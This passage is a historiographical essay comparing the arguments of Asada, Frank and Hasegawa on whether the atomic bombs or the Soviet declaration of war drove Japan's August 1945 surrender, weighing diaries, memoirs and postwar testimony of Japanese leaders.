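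In *TSUYOSHI HASEGAWA vs. SADAO ASADA*, an exchange of letters prompted by Asada's review of Hasegawa's book, Hasegawa traced Asada's version to an editor's commentary in *Shusen shiroku*, the Foreign Ministry's collection of documents on the end of the war. He said that none of the documents in the same chapter records the proposal. Asada replied that he trusted the editor, Ken Kurihara, because he was an outstanding historian and archivist who presumably had access to Togo. But Kurihara also co-edited the volume that contains Togo's more modest answer to Oi. Togo may well have hoped that repeating the enemy's threat to bomb more cities would lead the ministers to conclude for themselves that Japan should seek peace, but the cabinet changed nothing that afternoon.

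Asada next cites Koichi Kido, the lord keeper of the privy seal and Hirohito's closest adviser, who had a 35-minute audience with him on 7 August. Kido wrote in his diary only that the emperor gave his view of the situation and asked various questions. He later testified that Hirohito had said Japan must bow to the inevitable and end the war without delay, whatever happened to him personally, to prevent another such tragedy. Asada concludes that from then on the emperor was Japan's foremost advocate of peace.

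Hasegawa distrusts this because Kido worked hard after the war to present the emperor as the man who had saved his people, though on 30 July, after the Potsdam demand and while Japanese cities were burning, Hirohito had been worrying about the safety of the imperial house's three sacred treasures. *Japan's Surrender Decision and the Monarchy* adds that Hirohito, Kido and Togo all later blamed the rejection of the Potsdam terms entirely on the military. Hasegawa also cites the emperor's aide-de-camp, Shigeru Hasunuma, who testified that too little was known about Hiroshima on 8 and 9 August for the bomb to have affected Hirohito much. Asada thinks Togo and Kido were far better placed than Hasunuma to judge, and that Hirohito, a scientist, understood what the weapon could do.

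Kido's behaviour on 9 August is harder for Asada to explain. According to Frank, Suzuki told Kido after that day's council meeting that it had agreed on four conditions for accepting the Potsdam terms, and Kido at first went along with them. Prince Konoe and others then had to convince him that the Allies would treat four conditions as a refusal, and Hirohito backed the single condition only after that. Frank suspects that the two men feared the armed forces would disobey if the terms were stricter. But if Hirohito had been determined for two days to end the war whatever happened to him, his closest adviser should have needed less convincing.

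The emperor's conversation with Togo on 8 August is better evidence for Asada, because Hirohito undoubtedly spoke about the bomb. He told Togo that such a weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. In Asada's translation, he then said that Japan must not miss a chance to end it "by bargaining [with the Allied powers] for more favorable conditions now". Asada added the words in brackets. Hasegawa objects that the Soviet government was the only one Japan was trying to bargain with on 8 August, and he notes that the added words do not appear in the Japanese version of Asada's article.

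The sentence may not have meant that. In a different translation, printed in another article from History News Network, Hirohito thought it unwise to miss an opportunity for peace "by attempting to secure advantageous conditions". On that reading he was warning against bargaining, so it doesn't matter whom he thought Japan would be bargaining with. The reading also fits what he said next, that discussions of terms would never produce agreement and that he wanted the war over as soon as possible. If this reading is right, he was closer to accepting the Potsdam terms than Hasegawa allows, though he mentioned neither those terms nor Moscow.

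In *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States* (2025), Chijiwa, a historian at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, translates the remark in the older way, with favourable conditions as something the emperor wanted. Chijiwa is more interested in when the emperor made the remark. *Shusen shiroku* places the audience on the morning of 8 August, while the official annals of Hirohito's life, published in 2014, place it at 4.40 that afternoon. At noon, between those two times, a telegram arrived from Ambassador Sato in Moscow saying that Molotov would see him that night. Togo and Hirohito therefore almost certainly believed, when they talked, that the Soviet answer was hours away, and Chijiwa doubts that they would have abandoned mediation without waiting one more day for it.

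He even suggests that the telegram prompted the audience. That is possible, but the words in the annals are about the bomb. The telegram may explain why the two men met that afternoon without explaining why Hirohito was in a hurry. Togo later told Oi that he had advised the emperor at this audience to accept the Potsdam terms. When Oi pressed him on whether this meant giving up on Moscow, Togo became vague.

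Frank still holds that the bomb persuaded Hirohito to end the war. In *To Bear the Unbearable*, a 2020 article for the National WWII Museum, he writes that new evidence shows this and confirms Togo's account of the audience, but he doesn't identify the evidence. If he means the annals, they support him on what Hirohito said, but they also move the conversation to the afternoon, which strengthens the case that Hirohito was waiting for Stalin.

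Prime Minister Suzuki is the last of the three men. On the night of 8 August, according to the memoirs that Sakomizu published in 1973, Suzuki telephoned him to say that the weapon was now known to be an atomic bomb and that he would give his views on ending the war the next day. Asada stresses that Suzuki had made up his mind before he heard of the Soviet attack. Hasegawa prefers Sakomizu's earlier memoirs, of 1964, because the times in them make more sense:

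| | Sakomizu's 1964 memoirs | Sakomizu's 1973 memoirs |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted Suzuki's order | A physicist's report on Hiroshima, which Sakomizu passed on that evening | Confirmation that the bomb was atomic |
| What Suzuki wanted | Meetings of the council and cabinet on 9 August to discuss ending the war | To state his views on ending the war on 9 August |
| Sakomizu's night | Worked until 2 a.m., then went to bed thinking about Sato's meeting with Molotov | Worked through the evening on a text for Suzuki to read out |
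| News of the Soviet attack | About 3 a.m. | About 1 a.m. |

The journalist who telephoned Sakomizu with the news put the call at 4 a.m., which is closer to the 1964 version. In both versions, a report about the bomb led Suzuki to call for a discussion of ending the war, and he did so before anyone in Tokyo knew of the Soviet attack. This is the point that matters most to Asada. However, the 1964 memoirs weaken his case by showing that Sakomizu, at least, was still thinking about Moscow. Neither book records what Suzuki planned to propose.

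According to Suzuki's own life story, he concluded after Hiroshima that Japan had no alternative to ending the war, but only the invasion of Manchuria convinced him that the moment had come, and he then took responsibility for ending it. Asada leaves out the part about Manchuria.

Frank's own rule for weighing evidence makes this first premise harder to defend. He argues that historians should rely above all on evidence produced at the time, because memory is unreliable and witnesses acquire motives. Little such evidence survives for 7 and 8 August, and all of it except the brief entry in Kido's diary is about Moscow. Togo sent his urgent telegram to Sato at 3.40 p.m. on 7 August, right after the cabinet meeting at which he had supposedly proposed accepting the Potsdam terms. On 8 August Yonai told a fellow admiral that he expected the Soviet reply that day or the next. Hasegawa challenged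 Asada to explain the telegram, but Asada's letter in reply does not mention it.

The bomb very probably made Togo, Suzuki and Hirohito want to end the war sooner, and Hasegawa grants that it added urgency. The evidence that any of them had decided to accept the Potsdam terms without waiting for Moscow is much weaker. Asada argues that the bomb was the greater shock because it threatened the Japanese people directly and came as a surprise. Senior officers, however, later said the Soviet attack had shaken them more.

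### Whether the bomb made Ketsu-Go pointless

Frank's best argument is about strategy. An imperial conference in June 1945 had approved Ketsu-Go, a plan that depended on an American landing, and ruled out any other way of ending the war. If the United States could destroy Japan from the air with atomic bombs, it did not need to land, and the Japanese army could not hurt it enough to bargain. In Frank's words, Japan's military leaders then had "nothing to offer but national suicide".

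He takes this reasoning from Suzuki. In December 1945 Suzuki told American interrogators that the council had not believed air attack alone could defeat Japan, so it had prepared for one decisive battle at the landing point. After the bomb, Suzuki said, the council believed the United States would no longer try to land "when it had such a superior weapon", and decided to sue for peace.

Suzuki's statement cannot be true of the whole council. On 9 August Umezu told the emperor that the army could still deal the invaders a smashing blow, and on 14 August he, Anami and Toyoda were still prepared to fight. The statement is more believable as a description of Suzuki's own thinking. Before the surrender, at the cabinet meeting of 13 August, he had said that atomic bombs had nullified the traditional form of homeland defence, although the same day he also gave the Soviet advance as a reason to hurry.

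Hasegawa objects that Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural, so "the atomic bomb" in the English translation may refer to both bombs. In that case, Suzuki wasn't saying that Hiroshima had settled the matter before the Soviet attack. The objection is fair about timing, but it doesn't weaken the reasoning, because a second bomb would have strengthened the evidence that the Americans could stay offshore.

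Hasegawa also accuses Frank of inconsistency for trusting Suzuki's testimony while discounting that of generals and admirals who told the occupation authorities that Soviet entry had mattered more. Frank's choice is partly defensible, because Suzuki spoke four months after the events and most of the officers four years after. But Hasegawa points out that American interrogators had an interest in hearing that the bomb had won the war. If so, the officers' statements are more credible because they went against that interest, and Suzuki's testimony is less so.

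The army's planners did not think the bomb had ruined their plan. In September 1945, after the surrender, the army's Bureau of Military Affairs told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the army had remained confident in its preparations because an enemy could hardly use atomic bombs on a battlefield where the two sides were close together and the defending units were scattered. Anami also kept insisting that his troops could inflict terrible losses on a landing force. Hasegawa adds that the army was right about American intentions, since American planners never replaced the invasion with atomic bombing.

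Frank's research on the American side complicates that last point. Planners in Washington had expected six Japanese field divisions on Kyushu on the day of the landing. By August, codebreakers had identified fourteen. On 7 August General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked General Douglas MacArthur whether the landing was still sensible. MacArthur insisted it was, while the navy's commanders were preparing to oppose it. Marshall also had a subordinate look into using all further atomic bombs to support the landing instead of on more cities. The Japanese army's argument about close combat would not have applied to defenders whom the Americans bombed before their own troops came ashore.

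Even without the atomic bomb, the Americans might have called off the landing that Ketsu-Go depended on, because the Japanese had prepared for it so thoroughly. Nobody in Tokyo knew this, so it cannot have influenced the surrender. But it shows that Suzuki was right to see the plan's dependence on an American decision as its great weakness.

The emperor's doubts about Ketsu-Go were different from Suzuki's. Besides his remark about the military's poor record, Hirohito complained, according to Frank, that the beaches near Tokyo were not ready. He was saying that Japan would lose the battle, whereas Suzuki thought there would be no battle. Hirohito's complaints did not depend on the atomic bomb, and Frank himself says that reports had been undermining the emperor's confidence since July. The second premise therefore describes Suzuki's reasoning better than that of Hirohito, who made the decision.

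Asada and Frank both say that Hirohito mentioned the bomb when he made that decision, at the imperial conference on the night of 9–10 August. Hasegawa traces both claims to a single journal by Masahiko Takeshita, an army officer who was not in the room. Takeshita must have got his information from Anami, his brother-in-law. The participants whose recollections Hasegawa checked do not report the remark. The journal still has some value as evidence, since Anami opposed surrender on these terms and had little reason to invent an argument for it, but it is weak support for a claim about what moved the emperor. Four days later, Hirohito gave his senior officers two reasons together, the Soviet entry into the war and the enemy's "scientific power".

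Frank also cites a private letter that Hirohito wrote to his son, the crown prince, soon after the surrender. Hirohito blamed Japan's defeat on underestimating the Americans and British and on valuing fighting spirit above science, and he did not mention the Soviet Union. In a second article for the National WWII Museum, Frank treats "science" as a euphemism that includes the atomic bomb. But Hirohito was explaining why Japan lost a war of nearly four years. That war was already lost by August 1945, so his explanation doesn't show why Japan surrendered in that particular week.

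### A way to yield without blaming the army

Kido said in an April 1950 interview that military leaders could save some face when they surrendered if they could blame defeat on science rather than a lack of spirit or tactical skill. Suzuki had made a similar point, calling the bomb "an extremely favorable opportunity to commence peace talks".

This would help explain how such a divided government managed to surrender. But an excuse is useful only to someone who already wants to act, or nearly does. The bomb could have made surrender less humiliating for the army without being the reason anyone wanted it.

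Chijiwa finds little sign that anyone offered the generals this excuse when the decision was being made. Hirohito criticised them at the imperial conference. He could have told them instead that they had fought well and would have won the battle for the homeland, but that nobody could fight an atomic bomb. The bomb did not change the minds of Anami, Umezu and Toyoda either. The excuse may have been more useful with the public, and Hirohito did mention the new bomb in his broadcast.

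Kido had his own reasons to stress the bomb. He had promoted the attempt at Soviet mediation, and if the Soviet attack had forced the surrender, that policy would look like a disastrous mistake that the emperor had shared. In 1950 Japan was still under American occupation and people were still discussing whether Hirohito should abdicate. Chijiwa suspects that Kido stressed the bomb to hide the role of the Soviet attack. By 1967, when those dangers had passed, Kido was giving the bombs and the Soviet entry equal credit.

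The Soviet attack could serve as an excuse just as well as the bombs. When Prince Konoe heard of it, he said it might be a gift from heaven for controlling the army. Yonai said on 12 August that the bombs and the Soviet entry were both such gifts, because the government could surrender without admitting that conditions at home were the reason. Of the three premises, this one is the least useful for separating the bombs' effect from that of the other causes.

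### Nagasaki and the hundred bombs

Asada himself judges that the second bomb had minimal strategic value and was "unnecessary to induce Japan to surrender", though it probably confirmed what Hiroshima had shown. He connects it with Suzuki's new fear that the Americans would go on dropping atomic bombs instead of invading. Hasegawa goes further and thinks that Japan would have made the same decision without Nagasaki. The official history of Japan's Imperial General Headquarters found no record that treated the effect of the second bomb seriously.

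Frank gives Nagasaki a bigger part. While the army waited for its investigators to report on Hiroshima, Toyoda argued that even if the weapon was atomic, the Americans could have only a little radioactive material, so their bombs would be either few or not very powerful. He added that international opinion might stop them from using more. Frank considers these doubts rational. Japan's own small atomic bomb programme had produced no weapon, but it had taught senior officers how hard it was to make the material for one. Frank infers that a demonstration explosion would not have persuaded them either, since it would have proved only that the Americans had owned one bomb.

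A second bomb three days later was much harder to explain away, and Frank calls it "devastating news" for the doubters. That afternoon Anami, the army minister, told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred atomic bombs, that they could drop three a day, and that Tokyo could be next. His figure was far too high, as the Americans expected to produce only about seven more before 1 November. But Frank takes it as proof that Nagasaki had convinced Anami that the United States had a real arsenal.

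Nagasaki may have convinced Anami that the enemy could destroy a city every eight hours, but he went on demanding four conditions and defending Ketsu-Go. Frank finds it hard to imagine how Anami thought telling his colleagues this could persuade them to keep fighting. The claim may have frightened some of the other ministers, but the cabinet remained divided that evening. Anami, at least, did not see the threat of unlimited atomic bombing as a reason to accept the terms, which counts against the view that the bomb had visibly destroyed the army's strategy.

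Asada and Frank also disagree about Nagasaki. Suzuki's argument that the Americans no longer needed to land holds only if the Americans had many bombs. If Japan's commanders reasonably doubted this until 9 August, as Frank says, then Hiroshima alone had not convinced them that Ketsu-Go was pointless, and it took Nagasaki to do so. But by the time news of Nagasaki reached the council, the Soviet Union had been at war with Japan for hours and the six men were already arguing about the terms of surrender. Asada avoids this difficulty by resting his case on Hiroshima, but his case then depends on the disputed evidence of 7 and 8 August being right.

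## The argument that the Soviet entry decided the surrender

In *Racing the Enemy* (2005) and his 2007 essay, Hasegawa argues that Japan's leaders had counted on Soviet neutrality in both their diplomacy and their plans for defending the homeland. On the night of 8 August, officials in Tokyo were still waiting to hear what Molotov would tell Ambassador Sato. In Hasegawa's account, the Soviet attack ruined both the diplomacy and the military plans. It also gave Japan's leaders a reason to surrender quickly, because they thought the Americans were more likely than Stalin to spare the imperial house.

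The idea is older than Hasegawa's book. Wilson credits the historian Ernest May with first suggesting it in 1955, and in 1969 Britain's official history of the war against Japan called the Russian declaration of war the decisive factor. But Hasegawa supported the idea with far more Japanese and Soviet evidence, and he stated it more cautiously than many who repeat it. In *Response to Critics of My Book*, published by History News Network, he wrote that the Soviet entry had a far greater impact than the bombs, but that neither was a "knockout punch". He thinks the immediate cause of the surrender was the emperor's decision, which a small group of officials worked hard to bring about.

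He repeated the argument in a 2019 interview that the *Asia-Pacific Journal* reissued as *What role did the atomic bombings … play in Japan's decision to surrender in the Pacific War?* (2023). There he conceded that he had no "smoking gun". The Japanese government burned most of its papers at the end of the war, and the Imperial Household Agency's records and Anami's diary remain closed.

*Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa* is Frank's 38-page response to Hasegawa's book. He praised the book highly and accepted much of it, including part of its argument about Soviet mediation.

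### The hope of Soviet mediation

By July 1945 the Soviet Union was the only major power not at war with Japan. Togo and the others who wanted to negotiate thought Stalin had enough standing to deal with Washington. As Wilson points out, they could also expect him to want to help, since any American gain in Asia would come at Soviet expense. Japan dropped its peace feelers in Switzerland and Sweden and prepared to offer Stalin territory.

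The Allies had already offered Stalin more. At Yalta Roosevelt had promised him southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and concessions on the ports and railways of Manchuria, and Stalin believed he had to conquer these places to be sure of getting them. Until his armies were ready, he wanted Japan to keep hoping. When Moscow gave notice in April that it would not renew the neutrality pact, Molotov assured Sato that the pact would stay in force for another year. On 17 July Stalin told Truman about the Japanese request for mediation and said he preferred to "lull the Japanese to sleep". Truman, who knew of the request from intercepted cables, agreed.

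Moscow deceived Togo until the end. A journalist at the Domei news agency telephoned him and Sakomizu with the news of the Soviet attack, and remembered that both were dumbfounded and that Togo kept asking whether he was sure. Sakomizu wrote that he felt "as if the ground on which I stood was collapsing". Togo's deputy, Shun'ichi Matsumoto, described the foreign minister's rage. Hasegawa interprets Matsumoto's account to mean that Togo then pushed to accept the Potsdam terms partly to make up for his mistake in trusting Moscow.

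Frank objects to Hasegawa's description of Soviet mediation as Japan's "last hope". He says it was the last hope of Togo, Konoe and their allies, but that Anami, Umezu and Toyoda put their hope in Ketsu-Go and merely tolerated the approach to Moscow. He also points to how slowly the government pursued mediation, when leaders who all saw it as their only way out would surely have moved faster. In their early contacts with the Soviets, Japanese diplomats did not intend to reveal that they wanted a mediator. When the bomb fell on Hiroshima, the government had still not endorsed any terms for Prince Konoe to take to Moscow.

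This objection is sound for the three hard-liners. But Frank accepts that the Soviet attack influenced Togo's side more than the bombs did, and it was Hirohito, not the hard-liners, who decided to surrender. He had shared both hopes. Frank describes him as in effect a member of the war party until the second half of June, when defeat on Okinawa became certain, and says that from then on he also wanted to speed up the approach to Moscow. If Hirohito had largely lost faith in Ketsu-Go by August, as Frank believes, mediation was the only alternative to accepting the Allied terms, and the Soviet attack removed it.

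Hirohito's behaviour on the morning of 9 August fits this explanation. According to a statement Wilson takes from Asada, Hirohito summoned Kido and told him that the Soviet entry made it "all the more urgent" to find a way to end the war. He then sent Kido to talk frankly with Suzuki. Wilson warns that the exact words are suspect, but the emperor certainly acted at once. Frank agrees that the news from Manchuria prompted Hirohito to make the government face the question of terms, but adds that this was not the same as surrendering, and that early that afternoon Kido still accepted four conditions. The phrase "all the more urgent" also implies that Hirohito already thought the matter urgent, presumably in part because of Hiroshima.

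### Three days without a meeting

Hasegawa proposes to judge how much each event shocked Japan's leaders by how they responded. The Supreme War Council met three days after Hiroshima but only about six hours after the government learned of the Soviet attack. Wilson finds the three-day delay inexplicable if the bomb had caused a crisis, and compares it with the American response to two emergencies. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman flew from Missouri to Washington and met with thirteen senior officials within 24 hours. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers assembled less than three hours after he heard about the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

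But the council's meeting of 9 August was already being arranged before the Soviet attack. After his audience on 8 August, Togo proposed to Suzuki that the council meet as soon as possible to discuss the bombing of Hiroshima. Suzuki gave the order, but Sakomizu found that some military members had other engagements and could not come until the next morning. Asada calls this delay "criminal", while Hasegawa takes it as a sign of how little the bomb had alarmed the military members.

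He also answers that the council meeting on 9 August was not the one Sakomizu had arranged, because the rules required a new summons. He bases this on information from another researcher, with no supporting document, and admits that Sakomizu's preparations made the new summons easier. Even if he is right about the procedure, the same six men would have met that morning if the Soviet Union had stayed neutral. The speed of the meeting is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the Soviet attack.

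According to Wilson, Yonai told his confidant, Rear Admiral Sokichi Takagi, on 8 August that the next day's council would discuss the independence of "East India", which Wilson thinks was a euphemism for withdrawing 30,000 troops from Burma. Yonai did not say that Hiroshima was on the agenda. But he may have spoken before Togo made his request, since the sources disagree on whether Togo saw the emperor that morning or late that afternoon.

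The delay after Hiroshima still needs explaining. Nobody arranged an imperial conference on 7 or 8 August, although Hirohito had the power to call one. Yet Japan's leaders could act fast when frightened. On 14 August, American aircraft dropped leaflets telling the public about the secret surrender negotiations. Kido went to the emperor within minutes of seeing one, Suzuki soon joined them, and they brought that day's meeting forward by two hours.

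The delay was partly because information about Hiroshima arrived slowly and the army insisted on waiting for its investigators, whereas a declaration of war needed no investigation. The government was also expecting an answer from Moscow. Both reasons make the delay a less reliable measure of shock, because leaders who were badly shaken by the bomb might still have waited a day or two for Stalin. But the wait for Moscow does support Hasegawa's claim that the bomb had not yet led the government to abandon mediation.

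Frank shows that the order of events can easily support a different conclusion. Toyoda recalled that on the morning of 9 August the council was at first "bullish" about continuing the war, although its members knew about both Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. Frank says they agreed on a set of terms for the first time later, after hearing about Nagasaki. He argues that if chronology is the guide, Nagasaki deserves the credit. Hasegawa replies that the news of Nagasaki did not change anyone's position. This is a better kind of evidence than the order of events, but it also counts against his own case, because the Soviet attack did not change the hard-liners' position that day either.

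### The attack the army hoped would not come

Stalin began serious preparations for war with Japan in October 1944, and his commanders chose August for the attack because the troops would be in place and the weather would be good. The bombing of Hiroshima probably made him attack sooner. His appointment book for 6 August is blank, and Hasegawa suspects that he was in shock, fearing that Japan would surrender before he could join the war. When Sato asked on 7 August for a meeting with Molotov, Stalin learned that Japan was still fighting and brought the attack forward by 48 hours. If Hasegawa is right, the bombing helps explain why the Soviet attack followed so soon after it.

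Molotov's declaration put the Soviet Union at war from 9 August, which Sato assumed meant midnight in Moscow. Soviet troops crossed the border at midnight in the Far East, when it was 6 p.m. in Moscow. Molotov had handed Sato the text less than an hour earlier. He had given Sato permission to cable the news to Tokyo, but Sato's telegram never left the Moscow telegraph office.

Frank puts the Soviet attacking force at about 1.6 million men, with more than 5,000 combat aircraft and more than 5,000 armoured vehicles. It struck Manchuria and Korea from several directions and advanced so fast that some units stopped only when they ran out of fuel. The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, was large on paper, but it had been sending men and equipment home since late 1944 and had filled the gaps with untrained units. Staff officers estimated it had the fighting power of six and two-thirds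 divisions. In June Umezu had told the emperor the army was a mere skeleton whose ammunition would run out after one major battle.

The General Staff knew that an attack was possible. The imperial conference of 8 June adopted a forecast that the Soviet Union might enter the war in the summer or autumn. By the end of the month, Soviet forces in the Far East had grown well beyond their 1941 strength, and at that rate would be ready by August. Yet in early July the staff concluded that an attack was unlikely in 1945 and that large operations would probably come after February 1946, though it advised extreme vigilance in August and September.

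The officers who studied the Soviet army were more worried than their superiors. At a meeting in late July, Colonel Suenari Shiraki warned that the Soviet attack could come as early as 10 August. Colonel Suetaka Tanemura, who ran the war guidance section and wanted to keep the Soviet Union neutral at almost any cost, replied that Stalin was "not so stupid as to attack Japan hastily". Tanemura expected Stalin to wait until the Americans had landed. He had better connections than Shiraki, and the army adopted his view. As late as 8 August, the Bureau of Military Affairs was studying how to answer a Soviet ultimatum to leave the Asian mainland. It preferred to give in and then keep the Soviet Union neutral, or even draw it into the war against the Americans and British.

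Asada argues that the army had watched the Soviet build-up too closely to be greatly shocked by the attack. Hasegawa conceded to him that the General Staff had been divided, which weakens his book's claim that the attack took the army completely by surprise. But Hasegawa's main point survives, because the army had chosen to plan on a different assumption despite the warning, and it could still have been shocked when that gamble failed.

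### Had the army written off Manchuria?

Frank's strongest objection is that losing Manchuria did not matter to Ketsu-Go. The Kwantung Army secretly planned to give up everything except a small triangle in the south-east, along the Korean border, and did not tell the units guarding the frontier. Frank compares this to defending the United States by withdrawing every soldier to Florida, Georgia and parts of two neighbouring states. The Japanese army had therefore already accepted the loss of most of Manchuria, and it still had its divisions on Kyushu.

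Hasegawa replies that the plan was only for the worst case, and that the army, though ready to sacrifice Manchuria, was still counting on Soviet neutrality. Good contemporary evidence supports him. In June Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, told a meeting that peace with the Soviet Union was one of the "fundamental conditions" for continuing the war with the United States, and the council agreed that Soviet entry would "determine the fate of the Empire". Major-General Masakazu Amano, head of operations at Imperial General Headquarters, admitted to American interrogators after the war that Japan had no definite plan for holding off the Soviets for long while it fought the decisive battle against the Americans. Even Asada writes that the Soviet entry meant the "strategic bankruptcy of Japan".

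Frank is right that the army had accepted the likely loss of Manchuria, and Hasegawa is right that it had no way to deal with a war on two fronts. But the men in charge of Ketsu-Go did not conclude that the plan was finished, and their conclusion is what matters for the surrender. Umezu told the emperor at the first imperial conference that the Soviet entry was unfavourable but did not invalidate Ketsu-Go. In its September report to the Diet, the Bureau of Military Affairs complained that it had not expected to fight on two fronts, but insisted that the Soviet attack had not directly affected its confidence in winning the battle for the homeland. It had dismissed the atomic bombs in much the same way.

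The Japan Times summed up Hasegawa's argument in a 2005 review of his book by saying that the Japanese military, faced with Soviet tanks, "knew the game was up". Some officers later said this, but the army's leaders did not act as if they believed it.

### Toyoda, Ikeda and Kawabe

Lieutenant-General Sumihisa Ikeda, who directed the government's General Planning Agency, told American interrogators that when he heard of the Soviet attack, he felt that "our chances were gone". He had served in the Kwantung Army and had often warned its commander that Japan could not continue the war if the Soviet Union joined it. But he knew better than most officers how weak that army was, so his reaction may not have been typical.

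Toyoda's testimony matters more because he sat on the council. In August 1949 he said that the atomic bombs were one cause of the surrender but that the Soviet entry "did more to hasten the surrender". He said it had made any reasonable plan of operations impossible and ended the attempt at mediation, so it was time to accept the Potsdam terms. This is almost exactly Hasegawa's argument. But Toyoda opposed accepting the terms until the emperor overruled him on 14 August 1945. He may have privately recognised that the war was hopeless while defending the navy's official position, or he may have revised his recollections four years later.

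Kawabe is the most interesting of the three witnesses because he also kept a diary. On 7 August he wrote that reports of the new weapon at Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him. He added that the military situation was growing more difficult and that Japan must be tenacious and fight on. His entry for 9 August opens with "The Soviets have finally risen!", and in it he admits that his judgement had been wrong. Yet he again rejected peace, this time for the honour of the Japanese race.

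Asada quotes the second entry to show that the Soviet attack did not weaken the army's will. Hasegawa thinks it reveals a greater shock than the first. He points to the exclamation mark and to Kawabe's description of his reaction to Hiroshima as *shigeki* (a stimulus) rather than *shogeki* (a shock). The choice of noun is weak evidence for this reading. Kawabe had also campaigned for Soviet neutrality, so he had personal reasons to be upset when the policy failed.

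After Hiroshima, Kawabe resolved to keep fighting, but after the Soviet attack he also wanted to proclaim martial law, dismiss the cabinet and set up a military dictatorship. Hasegawa thinks he was trying to forestall the civilians, whom he now expected to press for peace. If so, a senior general saw on the morning of 9 August that the Soviet entry endangered the war party at home in a way that Hiroshima had not. Frank draws the opposite lesson, that however shocked he was, Kawabe still wanted to continue the war. The two readings are compatible, since the attack could have strengthened the case for surrender in Togo's eyes while making Kawabe more determined to prevent it.

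In November 1949 an interviewer for the occupation asked Kawabe whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet entry had done more to end the war. He said the bomb had affected the army gradually, because it had not hit Tokyo, officers were used to B-29 raids, and most did not realise at first that the weapon was atomic. The Soviet entry was "a great shock when it actually came", because they had dreaded it for so long. But he said he could not give a definite answer, because the two events had come in such quick succession. Hasegawa counts everything before that last remark as support for his argument. Those earlier remarks do refute Asada's claim that an expected attack could not be a shock, but Kawabe declined to rank the two events when asked, and it seems wrong to rank them on his behalf.

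Frank discounts Kawabe and Toyoda because they spoke years after the events, which is a reasonable worry about Toyoda in particular. But the Army Ministry gave the occupation authorities a similar answer on 16 November 1945, a month before the Suzuki interview on which Frank relies. It stated that the Soviet entry had "the most direct impact on Japan's decision to surrender". Asada's side also has late witnesses. Sakomizu, for example, stated in May 1949 that the war could have ended in a similar way without the Russian declaration. Late testimony is a reason to treat individual memories with care, but it does not favour either explanation.

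### Surrendering to the Americans in time

Finally, Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack made Japan's leaders prefer to surrender to the Americans. Before 9 August they had resented the Americans for demanding unconditional surrender and had looked to Moscow for help. After the attack, the longer the war continued, the more territory the Soviet Union would hold and the stronger its claim to share in the occupation would be. A communist government was also unlikely to protect the emperor, whereas the Potsdam Proclamation had at least not ruled out keeping him.

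The best single piece of evidence for this part of Hasegawa's argument is a remark by Suzuki. On 13 August Anami asked Suzuki to delay the decision on the Byrnes note. Suzuki refused, saying that if they missed that day, the Soviets would take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria, Korea and southern Sakhalin, and that would ruin Japan. He said the government had to make peace "when we can deal with the United States". The quotation comes from a popular Japanese history by Toshikazu Hando. Hasegawa believes that the book rests on reliable material, but Hando cites no source for the quotation, so nobody can check it.

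Suzuki had some reason to worry about Hokkaido, the northernmost of the main islands. The Fifth Area Army had 114,000 soldiers to defend it, spread over three distant areas, with a division in the east, another at the northern tip and a brigade around Tomakomai. It considered part of the eastern coast indefensible and had prepared nothing at Rumoi, where the Soviets intended to land. According to Wilson, the Soviets planned to take southern Sakhalin and then send the 100,000 men of the Sixteenth Army across to Hokkaido.

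Frank has given two different assessments of whether a Soviet landing could have worked. In *Downfall* he wrote that the Soviets had enough shipping to move three assault divisions in stages and that their chances looked very good. In his commentary on Hasegawa he stresses that they could land only small numbers of light infantry, with few tanks or heavy guns. When they attacked Shimushu, at the northern end of the Kurils, after the emperor's broadcast, the modest Japanese garrison nearly destroyed the landing force. Wilson answers that Japan's leaders would have had to assume that the Americans might lend the Soviets the ships.

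The assessments are easier to reconcile if one separates Hokkaido from the rest of Japan. The Soviets could not have joined an invasion of Kyushu or the Tokyo plain, so Umezu had grounds for saying that Ketsu-Go was still possible. But the Soviets might well have taken Hokkaido, which was thinly defended, within weeks. That was enough for Suzuki, because a Soviet army there would have given Stalin a say in the future of the throne. Stalin did ask Truman for an occupation zone on Hokkaido, and for part of Tokyo.

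Suzuki's remark helps to explain why the government did not haggle over the Byrnes note, but he made it three days after Hirohito had first decided to accept the Potsdam terms. Frank objects that the emperor decided this before anyone in Tokyo had an accurate picture of the fighting in Manchuria. Hasegawa answers that Soviet entry mattered politically, whatever was happening at the front. This is a convincing defence of his argument about mediation, because the chance of mediation ended when Molotov read out the declaration of war. But it implies that the speed and scale of the Soviet advance had little part in the first decision.

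Hasegawa relies on Mamoru Shigemitsu, a former foreign minister, to connect the fear of Soviet influence with that decision. Shigemitsu went to see Kido at about 4 p.m. on 9 August. Kido then had the long audience with Hirohito, after which the emperor backed the single condition. Shigemitsu's memoirs, published in 1952, record that he warned Kido what further Soviet expansion would mean for the imperial household, so Kido would have heard this argument before the audience. But Shigemitsu also pleaded that only the emperor could overcome the army's resistance, and nobody knows which point Kido passed on. Hasegawa admits that the influence of the Soviet factor on Hirohito is hard to document and that his own account is partly conjecture.

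Hasegawa is less persuasive about the gaps in the record. Japan's leaders rarely mentioned the Soviet Union in their discussions after 9 August, and he interprets this silence as denial by men who could not face having been fooled. They may well have been embarrassed, but if both remarks about the Soviet attack and silence about it show that it mattered, no record of those discussions could count against his argument.

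The government's public statements support both explanations. Hirohito's broadcast of 15 August mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet Union, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet entry but not the bomb. A subordinate of Sakomizu drafted the second message, and Hasegawa says he does not know why the two differ. The officials may have chosen the reason that each audience would accept more easily. They badly needed to persuade the soldiers, because the commanders in China and South-East Asia, who led between a quarter and a third of Japan's troops, had at first replied that they would not obey an order to surrender.

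Suzuki gave both reasons on the radio on 15 August. He said that the Soviet entry had led the cabinet to its final decision, and that the atomic bombs, which the enemy would clearly go on using, threatened the nation's existence and the basis of the *kokutai*.

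## Blockade, firebombing and fear of unrest as causes of the surrender

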